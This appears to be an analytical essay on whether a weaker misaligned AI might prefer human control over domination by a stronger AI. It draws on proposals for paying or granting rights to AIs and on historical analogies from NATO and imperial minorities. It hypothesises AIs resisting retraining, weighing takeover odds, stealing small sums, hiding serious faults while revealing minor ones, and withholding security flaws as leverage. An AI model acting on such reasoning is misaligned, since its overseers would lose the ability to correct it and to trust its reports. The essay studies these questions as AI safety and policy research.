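An AI can also be too risk-averse. Forethought points out that such an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. It might never attempt a takeover, but it would keep taking small things it was sure of getting.

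Developers don't need to set an AI's risk aversion precisely, though. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would still accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a developer could easily afford if the AI's work was valuable enough.

It is harder to know whether an attitude learned from small gambles would last when the stakes were enormous. Forethought reports that in its first experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high stakes. But nobody can safely test an AI with a real chance to take over the world. The method is also better suited to C than to a system like A. If A became almost certain that it would succeed, the method would offer little protection, because no promise of payment could seem more reliable than a takeover.

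### Paying a misaligned AI to come forward

Redwood Research describes how people could pay an early misaligned AI, such as its fictional CoCo-Q, to reveal itself. AIs are not legal persons, so a foundation would hold the money, and its trustees would represent the AI's interests and sign contracts for it. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, which in C's case might be more servers for the archive. The developer would also train the AI on documents about the deal, so that copies working elsewhere would know about it.

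The proposal is for AIs with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Without a deal, such an AI has to hope that a later AI takes over and then does something for it. The later AI might share the early AI's goals, but this is unlikely, and almost impossible if the early AI wants something for itself. The later AI might reward the early AI for past help, but the two can't agree on terms before the later one exists. The early AI could also try to shape the later one's training, but its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better than they did while working in secret. C is better placed, because A already exists and could make it an offer.

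Redwood Research argues that even an AI that wants as many resources as possible might accept a deal to help humans stay in control. Suppose C could expect to get 0.5 per cent of all future resources on its own, but would give this up by helping. Its help would raise the chance that humans stay in control from 70 to 80 per cent. If C also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humans would then keep their promise, it has a 40 per cent chance of receiving its share, so it should accept any offer above 1.25 per cent of future resources. Humans could then expect to keep about 79 per cent of those resources, compared with 70 per cent without the deal.

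A deal could also make human control much more attractive to a C with more ordinary ambitions. Human control was worth 0.05 to C in the earlier example, where it could achieve at most a tenth of its aims. Suppose people promise C a foundation that would let it achieve three-tenths of its aims, but it would get nothing if they broke their promise. C should reveal itself if it thinks the chance that they will keep their promise is above 17 per cent. At 60 per cent, the deal is worth 0.18, and A would have to offer more than that.

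C would also have a reason to defend human control, because the foundation can pay later only if people are still in charge. A daily wage would give C a similar reason, as long as C expected the wage to continue.

How much C would want in return for its help depends on how much it would lose by helping. In one of Forethought's examples, a task would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return, while the AI in the $394 example would do it for $1.99.

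### Three objections to deals

C has good reason to doubt that people would pay. It can't sue them, and its developer controls nearly everything it sees, including any evidence that the foundation exists. Developers also test AIs with fake offers, which makes real ones harder to believe. And a company can't bind a future government, which might refuse to give a misaligned AI anything.

Forethought, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden and others, suggests that developers should start paying AIs now and keep public records of it. They could also reserve a channel for real offers only. Capable AIs are good at working out what is true, so real payments should eventually become more believable than fake ones. Deals that both sides complete within days would avoid many of the problems with distant promises but would appeal mainly to AIs that want something modest.

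The second objection is that C would invite retraining by revealing itself. Redwood Research acknowledges that negotiating is riskier for the AI, because people can remember what they learn while the AI forgets the conversation by default. It therefore recommends that the company promise to compensate the AI for revealing its misalignment.

How well this answers the objection depends on the AI's goal. If C wants a bigger archive, the foundation can keep buying servers after engineers have retrained C, so C still gets something for its confession. If C wants to keep its present goal, the money is useless to it unless people also promise not to retrain it. They might agree, because researchers could learn a lot from a misaligned AI kept unaltered in a secure laboratory. But C would probably no longer run the library's archive.

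Payment could also attract false claims. Redwood Research notes that future AIs will learn about such deals from their training data, and some may claim to be misaligned when they aren't, or promise help they can't give. To avoid rewarding these claims, people would have to pay only AIs that are misaligned and able to help, which they can't always check straight away. If C shows them a flaw in the monitoring system, they can test it within hours, but they may need years to judge whether C did honest safety research.

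Paying an aligned AI by mistake may not cost much, however. Forethought argues that it would probably spend the money on things people value anyway. People would lose more by paying a misaligned AI that revealed a minor fault to earn their trust while hiding a serious one.

### Contracts and property for AIs

A foundation would have to make a separate deal with each AI. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. They illustrate the dilemma with the following payoffs.

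| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Giving AIs only a right not to be shut down or retrained might not help. Salib and Goldstein show that such a right could bring peace under these payoffs, but that it would fail if the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would also have little reason to respect the right once doing so became burdensome, and AIs would know this.

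A contract not to fight would also fail, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 trades make peace worth more to each side than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

If an AI discounts future trades heavily enough, no number of trades can outweigh the gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But on their figures, trade beats an attack only if the AI values each trade less than 0.06 per cent below the one before. At 0.1 per cent, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000. A risk of replacement has the same effect, so an AI that expected to be obsolete within a year might not wait for the gains from trade.

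Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects the other to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Rights therefore make peace possible, but both sides have to expect it.

The model treats all AIs as a single player, but C's incentives could differ greatly from A's. Suppose A would take nearly everything after a takeover and leave C with 50. C would then gain more from 17 trades than from a takeover, while A would still need 1,667. The same rights could give C a strong reason to keep the peace long before they gave A one. C would also depend on human courts to protect its property, unless the AIs had their own system for enforcing property rights.

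Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade discourages violence. Cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims tend to have less conflict between them today. But neither community could retrain the other to want different things, as people could with C. People could trade with C for years and still prefer a retrained C that did the same work without pay. The proposal would therefore help C only if the rights it gave C also protected it from retraining.

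### Why bargains with humans may not last

Goldstein uses a standard model of war to ask when humans and AIs roughly as powerful as humans would fight. Fighting destroys resources, so both sides should prefer some division of them to war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side then expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

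The two sides can't agree on a division if both are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AIs, because people have trouble measuring what AIs can do and have never fought one.

The problem is less serious for C. Suppose C's true chance of winning is 1 per cent and the humans know this, but C thinks it is 10 per cent. C then expects 0.08 from fighting and the humans expect about 0.79, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. A similar mistake would matter much more for A, because A is close to the humans in strength.

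Changes in power are a greater threat to C. Goldstein argues that people can't trust a bargain with AIs that will soon be much stronger, so people may attack them while they still can. He compares this to Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. C has the opposite problem, because newer systems will probably overtake it. People may need C's help against A this year but not next year, and they would then have little to lose by breaking their promise to it.

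Sometimes making a bargain changes who is stronger. Goldstein points out that an AI becomes weaker by agreeing to an off-switch. C would also become weaker if it told people about every flaw it knew in their security, because it would have nothing left to bargain with. It could protect itself by revealing one flaw at a time and getting something in return before revealing the next, but people would be in danger from the remaining flaws while it waited.

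People have one reason to keep paying an AI they no longer need. Later AIs may find out if people cheated it, and would then be less likely to come forward. This reason lasts only as long as people expect to need more such deals.

Goldstein also argues that a war with AIs could be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare civilians or stop at a river, but AIs may have no civilians or territory. If people went to war with A, they might struggle to tell which systems to spare, and C could be running in the same data centre. Goldstein suggests clearly separating civilian and military AIs, which would make C safer if people could rely on the separation.

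### Which misaligned AIs do better under human control

Without a deal, C prefers human control if (1 − *r*)*k* is greater than *a*, the share it expects once that control ends. The table applies this earlier condition to each version of C, using illustrative figures, and *r* now covers replacement as well as retraining and shutdown.

| What C wants | Chance that people ruin its aims (r) | Share of its aims otherwise (k) | C prefers human control if it expects less than |
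|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the existing archive online | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| To keep its present goal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The largest archive possible | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The first version of C satisfies the fourth premise most easily. The library already keeps the archive online for its own purposes, whereas A could do so with very few resources but might have no reason to. The second version satisfies the premise if it expects A to destroy or alter it, and more easily if people promise to keep an unaltered copy of it.

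C satisfies the premise only if A would leave it practically nothing or if people made it a large and believable offer. Risk aversion would make C more likely to satisfy it, since C would then value a modest archive almost as much as an enormous one. An AI that wanted something people find abhorrent, such as causing as much suffering as possible, would almost never satisfy the premise, because people should refuse to provide that whatever they got in return.

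C's original goal, to keep the archive growing forever, could belong with either the first or the third. If C is satisfied with a few thousand new documents a year, the library can give it nearly all it wants. If C wants the archive to grow as fast as possible, the library's budget will always be an obstacle, and C may decide to accept the risk A poses.

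## Small states that invited a great power's protection

Small states have often had to decide which of two stronger powers to fear more. After the Second World War, most West European governments feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, and they asked the Americans to stay. Similarly, if a weaker misaligned AI came to want human control to last, it would be because it feared stronger AIs more than humans. The European case shows the drawbacks of such a choice and the conditions under which it makes sense.

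### Empire by invitation

The Norwegian historian Lundestad (1986), in *Empire by Invitation*, argues that American power expanded more strikingly than Soviet power in the first years after the Second World War. The United States had influence in most parts of the world, while the Soviet Union had little beyond its border areas. He also argues that if the United States had an empire in Western Europe, West Europeans had largely invited it.

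The record of their requests supports him. In 1945, Britain negotiated an American loan of $3.75 billion and agreed in return to let people exchange pounds freely for dollars. It did so in July 1947 but had to stop after about five weeks because it was running out of dollars. By then, the American secretary of state, George Marshall, had offered Europe further aid if its governments drew up a joint plan, and Britain and France had called a conference in Paris within weeks of his offer. The 16 countries that attended first asked for roughly $28 billion and eventually received about $13 billion. They had to lower trade barriers among themselves, and they needed American approval to spend the money they raised by selling aid goods.

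In March 1948, Norway heard that the Soviet Union might propose a pact like the one it was pressing on Finland, and asked Britain and the United States what help it could expect if attacked. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, used Norway's fears to urge the Americans to negotiate an Atlantic treaty. Twelve countries signed the treaty in April 1949, creating NATO. After the Korean War began in 1950, NATO's European members also obtained more American troops and an American commander.

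*Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009) describes what states gave up for American protection. Under a 1949 law, countries that received American military aid had to provide facilities and operating rights for American forces. The commander of NATO's forces in Europe was always an American general who reported to the president. The United States also tied its troops to the rearmament of West Germany, which alarmed France because German armies had invaded it three times in 70 years.

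Small states could refuse some of what their protector wanted. Before joining NATO, Norway announced that it would allow no foreign bases on its territory unless it was attacked or threatened with attack. It had also considered Sweden's proposal for a defence union with Norway and Denmark, independent of the United States and the Soviet Union. The talks failed in January 1949, largely because Norway's leaders doubted that the three countries could defend themselves. An alliance between C and B might also be unable to defend itself.

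### Why the weak might accept a stronger power

Weak states have reason to fear that a country that has just won a major war will dominate them, or go home and leave them to their enemies. Ikenberry (1998) argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that the United States reduced these fears by binding itself to international institutions. It promised to consult its allies and placed forces in a joint command, so it could not easily leave or act alone without their noticing. Its open political system also let allies track its decisions and lobby against those they opposed.

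The United States benefited too, because an order that others accept is easier to run than one that depends on constant force. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter from a later book, Ikenberry describes security as a service the Americans provided, and says the Western powers bound themselves in pacts of mutual restraint.

Neorealists predicted that NATO would weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. It survived, which Ikenberry attributes to binding institutions and American restraint. But its members may also have feared that Russia would recover, or found it easier to keep the alliance than to dissolve it.

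People have made few binding commitments to AI systems. If a developer wanted to reassure C in this way, it could give an outside body the power to block the retraining of any AI that had come forward. C would also have to trust that body, but the developer could no longer break its promise on its own.

Lake's explanation relies less on restraint. He sees hierarchy between states as an exchange in which the dominant state provides order and subordinate states obey some of its commands. Order means some security against violence, some security of property, and an expectation that others will keep their promises. The dominant state's authority can be narrow. For example, a country might let its protector veto its alliances but refuse to fight in the protector's wars. Like the subjects of Hobbes's sovereign, subordinate states have no reason to keep obeying once the protection stops.

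### Measuring what the weak gain

Lake measures how subordinate countries were to the United States between 1950 and 2000. His index of security hierarchy adds two parts and rescales the total so that the highest value in 1995, Panama's, equals 1. The first part is the number of American troops in a country relative to its population. The second is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of the country's allies that are not also American allies, so a country with no such allies scores 1 and one with three scores 0.25. A country that has no alliance with the United States scores 0 on this part. A separate economic index covers ties to the dollar and dependence on American trade.

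In an earlier study, Lake found that countries under a security hierarchy spend a significantly smaller share of national income on defence. *Rules and Enforcement* reanalyses his data with a different statistical model and finds the same. It estimates that a country scoring 0.1 higher on the security index spends a share about 14 per cent smaller. Economic dependence on the United States has no clear effect.

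More subordinate countries were also less likely to start military disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year was as high as 8 per cent for countries near the bottom of the security index, and below 1 per cent for those scoring between 2 and 3. In 1995, every country scored far below that range.

A protected state benefits from spending less on defence, and C could likewise put into its archive the resources it would otherwise use to fight A. But a state that stops arming itself is easier to conquer if its protector leaves. Some states also spend little because their protector prefers it. Lake notes that the United States effectively demilitarised West Germany's relations with its neighbours.

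The size of the benefit also seems to depend on where a country is. In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) find that most countries hosting American troops have lower defence burdens, but the effect varies with how secure their region is.

Lake reports three other effects of hierarchy. Subordinate states trade more, especially with others under the same protector. The protector is more likely to help them in a crisis, but it avoids promising this unconditionally because a state sure of rescue might act recklessly. In return, subordinate states tend to follow the protector into its wars, even when they have no direct interest in the outcome.

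He also argues that protection makes whole regions more peaceful. The United States had a lot of authority in North America and Western Europe, where there was little fear of war, and not much in South Asia, southern Africa and the Middle East, where there was much more. But he compares only eight regions, and the United States may have found it easier to lead regions that were already fairly peaceful. Southeast Asia doesn't fit the pattern well. Its regional association, ASEAN, developed almost entirely outside American authority and became a collective security organisation only after the Americans had left Vietnam. So weaker parties can sometimes build an order without a protector, although ASEAN's progress stalled in the late 1990s.

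### Whether it was an invitation

A government that invites a great power's protection does not always have its people's support. *The Marshall offensive and capitalist restoration in Europe* explains the Marshall Plan in terms of class, and identifies liberals and social democrats who were open to American-style mass production as its most willing European partners. But the French Communist Party, which later opposed the plan, had won more than a quarter of the vote in November 1946.

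However, voters could replace the governments that had invited the Americans, and later governments could withdraw the invitation. President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, which they did. When Hungary's government tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet army invaded. Whether a weak state can end the arrangement may be better evidence of its consent than who first asked for it.

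The protector can also influence what weak states choose. Lake explains that a dominant state can threaten to side with a country's rival unless that country accepts its authority too. The United States used the prospect of German rearmament in this way, and was prepared to rearm Germany without its allies' agreement. Dobson and Marsh, responding to talk of an American empire, point out that the United States could not topple inconvenient West European leaders, turn their countries into client states, or use economic aid to dictate what they did.

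The United States showed less restraint closer to home. *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations* notes that great powers control politics inside subordinate states by several means, including violence. In Panama, for example, American troops overthrew and seized the ruler in 1989, and in 1995 the country had the highest security score in Lake's index. Lake intends the index to capture authority that subordinates accept as legitimate, but counting soldiers can't show whether a country wanted them there. Hassan similarly objects that Lake's statistics reveal little about the motives of subordinate states.

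Ikenberry's review of Lake's book on hierarchy applies the idea of a bargain to both colonies and modern alliances, which it says differ in how much sovereignty the weaker party has signed over. But a colony may not have given up any sovereignty voluntarily.

The Soviet Union imposed order on Eastern Europe uninvited. In July 1947, Czechoslovakia agreed to attend the Paris conference on American aid, then withdrew within days because Stalin objected. Its later obedience therefore doesn't show that it preferred Soviet protection. This is consistent with Lundestad, who contrasts American influence with Soviet force, but it means that order alone, among states or AI systems, doesn't show that the weaker ones want a stronger one's protection.

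### When the protector threatens the protected

Denmark signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, and a 1951 agreement gave the United States military rights in Greenland, a Danish territory that now governs itself. President Donald Trump later threatened repeatedly to annex the island. *Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that he insisted this was a matter of national security.

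Denmark responded by granting the United States, its protector, more military access to Greenland. The White House published the new terms on 22 September 2026 as an *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* and the governments of Denmark and Greenland. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, allows the United States to expand its base at Pituffik and establish defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The United States can propose other defence areas, but all sides must agree on the details. If they can't agree within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

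The parties also reaffirmed Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination, so the United States got much less than ownership. But they wrote that they wished to reinforce the "permanent nature" of the defence arrangements. *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (Dazio and Manenkov, 2026) reports that the agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent. An independent Greenland might therefore find it hard to do what de Gaulle did.

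Denmark's parliament approved the agreement by 109 votes to none, according to Gândul's *Parlamentul Danemarcei a ratificat un acord de securitate*. The US Senate did not need to vote on it. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that the agreement looked more like a beginning than an end, and that he expects the United States to use it to seek more influence over security policy and the mining of strategic resources.

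A threatened state might concede more to its protector instead of leaving because the alternative would be worse. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of what it values under a restrained protector and would keep 30 per cent under a hostile rival. The protector can take almost 60 percentage points from it before the state would do better under the rival. If the state finds another source of protection that would leave it with 60 per cent, that limit falls to 30 points.

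European governments have been looking for such alternatives. Ruberry (2026) reports in *NATO backs US, Denmark deal over Greenland security* that experts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expect Europe's "hedging and diversification strategy" to continue. Denmark also wanted more countries involved in the existing arrangement. Jacobsen and Gronholt-Pedersen (2026) report in *Denmark says NATO shares responsibility for Arctic security under Greenland deal* that Denmark stressed NATO's role.

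Likewise, the more C feared A, the more the people who controlled C could demand from it. C might keep supporting them even if they treated it quite harshly, but it would also have more and more reason to look for another protector, such as B.

### When inviting a protector makes sense

West Europeans feared the Soviet Union more than the United States partly because it was closer. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, while the Americans were across an ocean and had been bringing their troops home. If the Europeans had simply sided against the strongest power, they would have sided against the United States, but its distance made it less likely to interfere in their affairs. People are not distant from C in this sense, because they own its servers and can rewrite its goal.

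A protector is also worth inviting only if it can keep the rival away. Finland had a long border with the Soviet Union, had just lost two wars against it, and could not count on Western help. So it turned down Marshall aid and signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in April 1948, but it kept its elected government. If C had to make a deal with A, it could not count on A to demand so little.

Limits on the protector matter most once the weaker side depends on it. Norway could refuse bases in peacetime and France could send American troops home, so neither had to rely entirely on American goodwill. C cannot refuse inspection or leave its developer, so people would have to set most of the limits on themselves, through rules about when they may retrain an AI that has helped them.

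Western Europe's protector was also the strongest party. The United States had the world's largest economy and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs, so Europeans worried more about whether it would defend them than whether it could. Humans may be weaker than A, so C would have to worry about whether they could defend it as well as whether they would.

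## Minorities that preferred imperial rule to a local majority

West European governments could ask American troops to leave, and France did. Minorities in an empire had no such power over their ruler, yet some feared its departure. In an independent country with elections, the largest group would probably govern, and it often wanted the same land, schools and government jobs as the minorities. Imperial officials might punish dissent harshly, but they rarely wanted minor government jobs for their own relatives. This reasoning was weaker in colonies such as Algeria, where settlers from the ruling country had taken much of the best land.

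C faces a similar choice between A and the people who control C. How much C should fear the end of human control depends partly on whether A could make a promise that C had reason to believe.

### Fearon's model of the commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon studied why such promises fail. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he gave two reasons why rational states may fail to agree on a settlement that would avoid war. They may gain by misrepresenting their strength or resolve, or one of them may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

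In 1998 he applied the second explanation to newly independent states. When an outside power leaves and the majority takes over the government, the minority can fight for its own state at once or accept the majority's rule. If it accepts, the government builds up its army and police before deciding how to treat the minority, which is by then too weak to enforce any promise of good treatment. The minority foresees this and may fight while the new state is still weak. This is a commitment problem, in which one side can't make a believable promise because it will later be strong enough to break it and will gain by doing so.

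Suppose the minority's region produces 40 units of income. The outside ruler takes 15, and the majority promises to take 20 after independence. If the minority fights at independence, it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping all 40 units and otherwise loses them all. War costs each side 5 units, so the minority's expected income from fighting is 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 units. Five years later, its chance of winning has fallen to 20 per cent, and its expected income from fighting is 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 units.

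| Outcome | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| The outside ruler stays | 25 | 0 |
| The majority keeps its promise | 20 | 20 |
| War at independence | 15 | 15 |
| The majority breaks its promise after five years | 3 | 37 |

After five years, the majority can prevent a revolt by leaving the minority just over 3 units, so the majority gains about 17 by breaking its promise. Fighting now is worth 15 to the minority and waiting is worth 3, so it fights. Both sides end up with less than they would have had if the majority had kept its word.

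The majority would therefore benefit from limiting what it can do later. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* makes this point about elections, since a majority party may cooperate before one and then become repressive once it controls the army and police. A payment of 12 units at independence would also make up the minority's loss, but only if the government could not take it back later.

An outside power could make the promise believable without staying to govern. If it might return and take the region away from a government that broke its word, the government would keep its promise as long as it thought the chance of this was above about 46 per cent. *Enforcing Alone* notes that a dominant group's guarantees to a minority may not be fully credible even where there has been no violence, so the lack of such a guarantor can matter there too.

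The minority may also fight over a danger it considers unlikely. If it rates a massacre as a loss of 200 units, a 2.3 per cent chance of one is enough to make fighting at independence better than accepting a promise that the majority would otherwise keep.

A very weak minority has no such option. If it had a 10 per cent chance of winning at independence, it would expect to lose a unit by fighting, so it would have to submit and hope for good treatment. C is probably closer to this minority than to one that could win half the time. C's best chance to act against A is before the humans leave, while it can still report A to someone able to shut A down.

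The breakup of Yugoslavia partly fits the model. *Understanding Civil War* (2005) describes how the Krajina Serbs, a minority in Croatia, began campaigning for autonomy in August 1990, as Croatia moved towards independence. They argued that if Croatia could leave Yugoslavia, they could leave Croatia. War followed in 1991, while Croatia's army was still weak. By 1995 the army was strong enough to retake most of the territory, and well over 100,000 Serbs fled.

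But Serbia's leaders had armed the Krajina Serbs and encouraged their fears, so the minority was not responding only to Croatia's inability to make a believable promise. The model also doesn't easily explain why Krajina's leaders refused a peace plan in early 1995, when their position was already getting worse.

### Syed Ahmad Khan and British India

Few minority leaders asked for an empire to stay as plainly as Syed Ahmad Khan, a Muslim educator who had founded a college at Aligarh in northern India. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, wanted Indians to elect part of the viceroy's legislative council and wanted to fill government posts by competitive examinations held in India. Khan opposed both demands in his *Speech of Sir Syed Ahmed at Lucknow* (1887). He spoke while Congress was meeting in Madras under a Muslim president, Badruddin Tyabji, according to Zaidi's *Contested Identities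 and the Muslim Qaum in Northern India, 1860-1900*.

Khan reasoned that if everyone voted by religion, Hindus would have four times as many votes as Muslims, because their population was four times as large. He compared this to a game in which one player has four dice and the other has one. He thought restricting the vote to people with high incomes would not help, since fewer Muslims had high incomes. Even half the seats would help little, in his view, because Muslims had nobody as well qualified as the Hindus, or willing to leave their business and pay to live in the capital. C might have the same problem if AIs agreed to give every system an equal vote, because A could still be much better at using its vote.

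In his *Speech of Sir Syed Ahmed at Meerut* (1888), Khan asked who would rule India if the British left with their army and weapons. He thought Hindus and Muslims could not share power equally and that there would be no peace until one had conquered the other. He expected that another European power would then invade and govern far worse than the British. He concluded that British rule should last for many years, "in fact forever".

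Khan wanted imperial rule to continue even though he said that Muslims could probably hold their own, and that Pathans from the mountains would help them if they couldn't. So a group may want an outside ruler to stay even if no rival is sure to dominate it. C might want human control to last, for example, if it feared losing its servers in a fight among evenly matched AIs.

Fear of the British also influenced his advice. In his reply to Tyabji, Khan wrote that Hindus had begun the rebellion of 1857 but that it had ruined Muslims and their noble families. He expected Muslims to suffer more than Hindus again if they joined a political agitation. He told his audience at Meerut that the government would watch them closely because they were such good fighters. This fear makes his public loyalty weaker evidence that he preferred British rule, just as fear of retraining would make C's good behaviour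 weaker evidence that C preferred human control.

Some upper-class Indians, both Hindu and Muslim, evidently also feared losing their rank under majority rule. Khan mocked Bengalis as cowards and said that men of good family would never accept rulers of humble birth. The United Indian Patriotic Association's pamphlet *The Indian National Congress* collected attacks on Congress by Hindus as well as Muslims, including one by the Raja of Bhinga, a Hindu landowner.

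Tyabji tried to solve the commitment problem. In his *Letter by Mr. Budruddin Tyabji to the "Pioneer"* (1888), he announced that all 12 of Congress's standing committees had accepted a new rule. If Muslim delegates objected to a subject unanimously or almost unanimously, Congress could not discuss it.

Khan welcomed the veto rule but still refused to join Congress. He said that the Muslim delegates from his province had not been properly elected, so they could not speak for its Muslims. He also thought that Muslims opposed every fundamental aim of Congress, so the veto would leave it with little to discuss. He did not mention another weakness, which was that the veto applied only to debates within Congress and could not bind a future government.

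Britain gave Muslims separate electorates in 1909, but it left in 1947, dividing its territory into India and Pakistan. Estimates of the number killed in the partition range from about 200,000 to 2 million. Most of the region where Khan had spoken became part of India, so the Muslims who stayed there remained a minority. But neither community conquered the other across the whole country, and no European power invaded.

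### Requests for a state or for safeguards

The Karen, a people of southern and eastern Burma, asked Britain for a separate state rather than continued imperial rule. Many Karen had served in the British army and police. In 1942, after Japan invaded, soldiers of a Burman nationalist army allied with Japan massacred Karen villagers. In August 1946, four Karen representatives travelled to London to ask for a Karen state within the British Commonwealth. They wanted to keep a link with Britain, but their main aim was to avoid rule by the Burman majority.

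British ministers received the delegates politely but did not give them a state. Burma became independent in January 1948, with the borders of a Karen state still undecided. A Karen general commanded the new army, and several of its best units were Karen. Within about a year, Karen forces were fighting the government on the outskirts of Rangoon, the capital. The general lost his command, the rebels failed to take the city, and the conflict has continued on and off since. The early fighting fits Fearon's model well, since the Karen would probably not have stayed so strong in the army.

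The Tamils of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, asked for safeguards. When the Soulbury Commission arrived in 1944 to consider a new constitution, the Tamil politician G. G. Ponnambalam asked it to reserve half the seats in parliament for the minorities combined and leave the other half to the Sinhalese, who were about 70 per cent of the population. The commission rejected this and instead gave thinly populated areas extra seats and recommended a clause forbidding parliament to pass laws that discriminated against any community.

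Ceylon became independent in February 1948. That year, its parliament passed a citizenship law that left most Tamils of recent Indian origin stateless. Ponnambalam opposed the law but joined the government a few weeks later. Britain's Privy Council, still Ceylon's highest court of appeal, later let the law stand despite the clause. In 1956, parliament made Sinhala the only official language, and in 1972 a new constitution dropped the clause.

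The Tamil case supports the claim that a majority's promises can weaken after an imperial ruler leaves. But it fits poorly with Fearon's prediction of early fighting, because the civil war began 35 years after independence, in 1983. The Tamils may have been too weak to fight in 1948, or may have expected politics to protect them.

In Nigeria, each of the three largest peoples dominated one of three regions. Before independence, smaller peoples in every region asked for their own states, and in 1957 Britain appointed a commission under Henry Willink to examine their fears. The commission found the fears genuine but advised against new states. Instead, it proposed constitutional rights, a national police force and a special board to develop the Niger Delta.

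Nigeria became independent in 1960 with its three regions intact. In May 1967, as the Eastern Region prepared to secede as Biafra, the military government divided the country into 12 states, two of them mainly for eastern minorities. Britain had refused to give these minorities their own states, but the military government did so once it needed allies against a stronger local rival. Many people in the two states sided with the government in the war that followed. C might also get better terms from humans while its help could decide the outcome.

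Of these four groups, only Khan's asked for imperial rule to continue unchanged. The Karen, Tamils and Nigerian minorities wanted some other protection from the majority. Their requests count against the fifth premise, that no other arrangement would serve the weaker AI better. An AI that feared A might likewise prefer secure hardware of its own to permanent human control.

Protestants in the north of Ireland did keep their ruler. Irish Protestants would have been a minority in a self-governing Ireland, and before the First World War they formed a militia of about 100,000 men and smuggled in rifles to resist self-government. Britain divided the island in 1921, and the north stayed in the United Kingdom. They succeeded partly because they were able to fight, and C may not be able to make a comparable threat. The division also left many Catholics in the north under a local Protestant majority,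 which discriminated against them in housing and local elections.

### Minorities that joined independence movements

These cases could mislead, because minorities that feared independence left petitions and sometimes fought wars, which historians study. Other minorities joined the majority against the empire. Tyabji was one of several Muslim presidents of Congress. Another, Abul Kalam Azad, led it for most of the 1940s and opposed the partition of India.

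In Egypt, many Coptic Christians took part in the 1919 uprising against Britain. Britain recognised Egypt's independence in 1922 but kept the right to protect minorities. Many Copts opposed both this protection and reserved seats for minorities in parliament. Copts won a good number of seats in the 1920s without a quota, but far fewer after army officers took power in 1952. Trusting the majority served them well for a while but gave them little security when the government changed.

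In Burma, leaders of the Shan, Kachin and Chin peoples made the opposite choice from the Karen. They agreed with the Burman leader Aung San at Panglong in February 1947 to seek independence together, and he promised them autonomy. Gunmen working for a political rival killed him five months later. The constitution gave the Shan state a right to secede after ten years, but the army seized power in 1962 and ended what autonomy the smaller peoples had. By then, Shan and Kachin groups had taken up arms.

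Some minority leaders changed their minds. Ponnambalam Arunachalam, a Tamil, was the first president of the Ceylon National Congress in 1919. He left about two years later because Sinhalese leaders had broken a promise to support a reserved Tamil seat in the west of the island. Britain still ruled Ceylon, so the Tamils could take their complaints to the British instead.

Minorities therefore did not reliably prefer a distant ruler, even when they had reason to worry about the majority. Some valued self-government for its own sake or trusted particular leaders. C cares only about its archive, so it would not value self-government for its own sake. But another AI might want freedom from human control even if it expected to have fewer resources afterwards.

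### Whether empires created the dangers they contained

Critics of empire argue that imperial rulers created or sharpened the divisions they later claimed to contain. If so, a minority's wish for protection shows that the ruler made the minority dependent, and is weak evidence that imperial rule was beneficial.

Khan's case gives this objection some support. In an 1883 speech at Patna, *We Constitute One Nation and Progress is possible by Mutual Cooperation*, he called Hindus and Muslims the principal limbs of India and said that religion was a matter of inner faith with no bearing on their relations. Five years later, he thought they could not share a government, so the division he feared was not fixed. British censuses had counted people by religion, and the separate electorates of 1909 gave politicians a reason to appeal only to their own community.

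But Khan changed his mind before the electorates were created, so they cannot explain the change. He was responding to Congress's demand for elections, which raised the question of who would win them. The prospect of majority rule could have worried him even without any British attempt to divide people.

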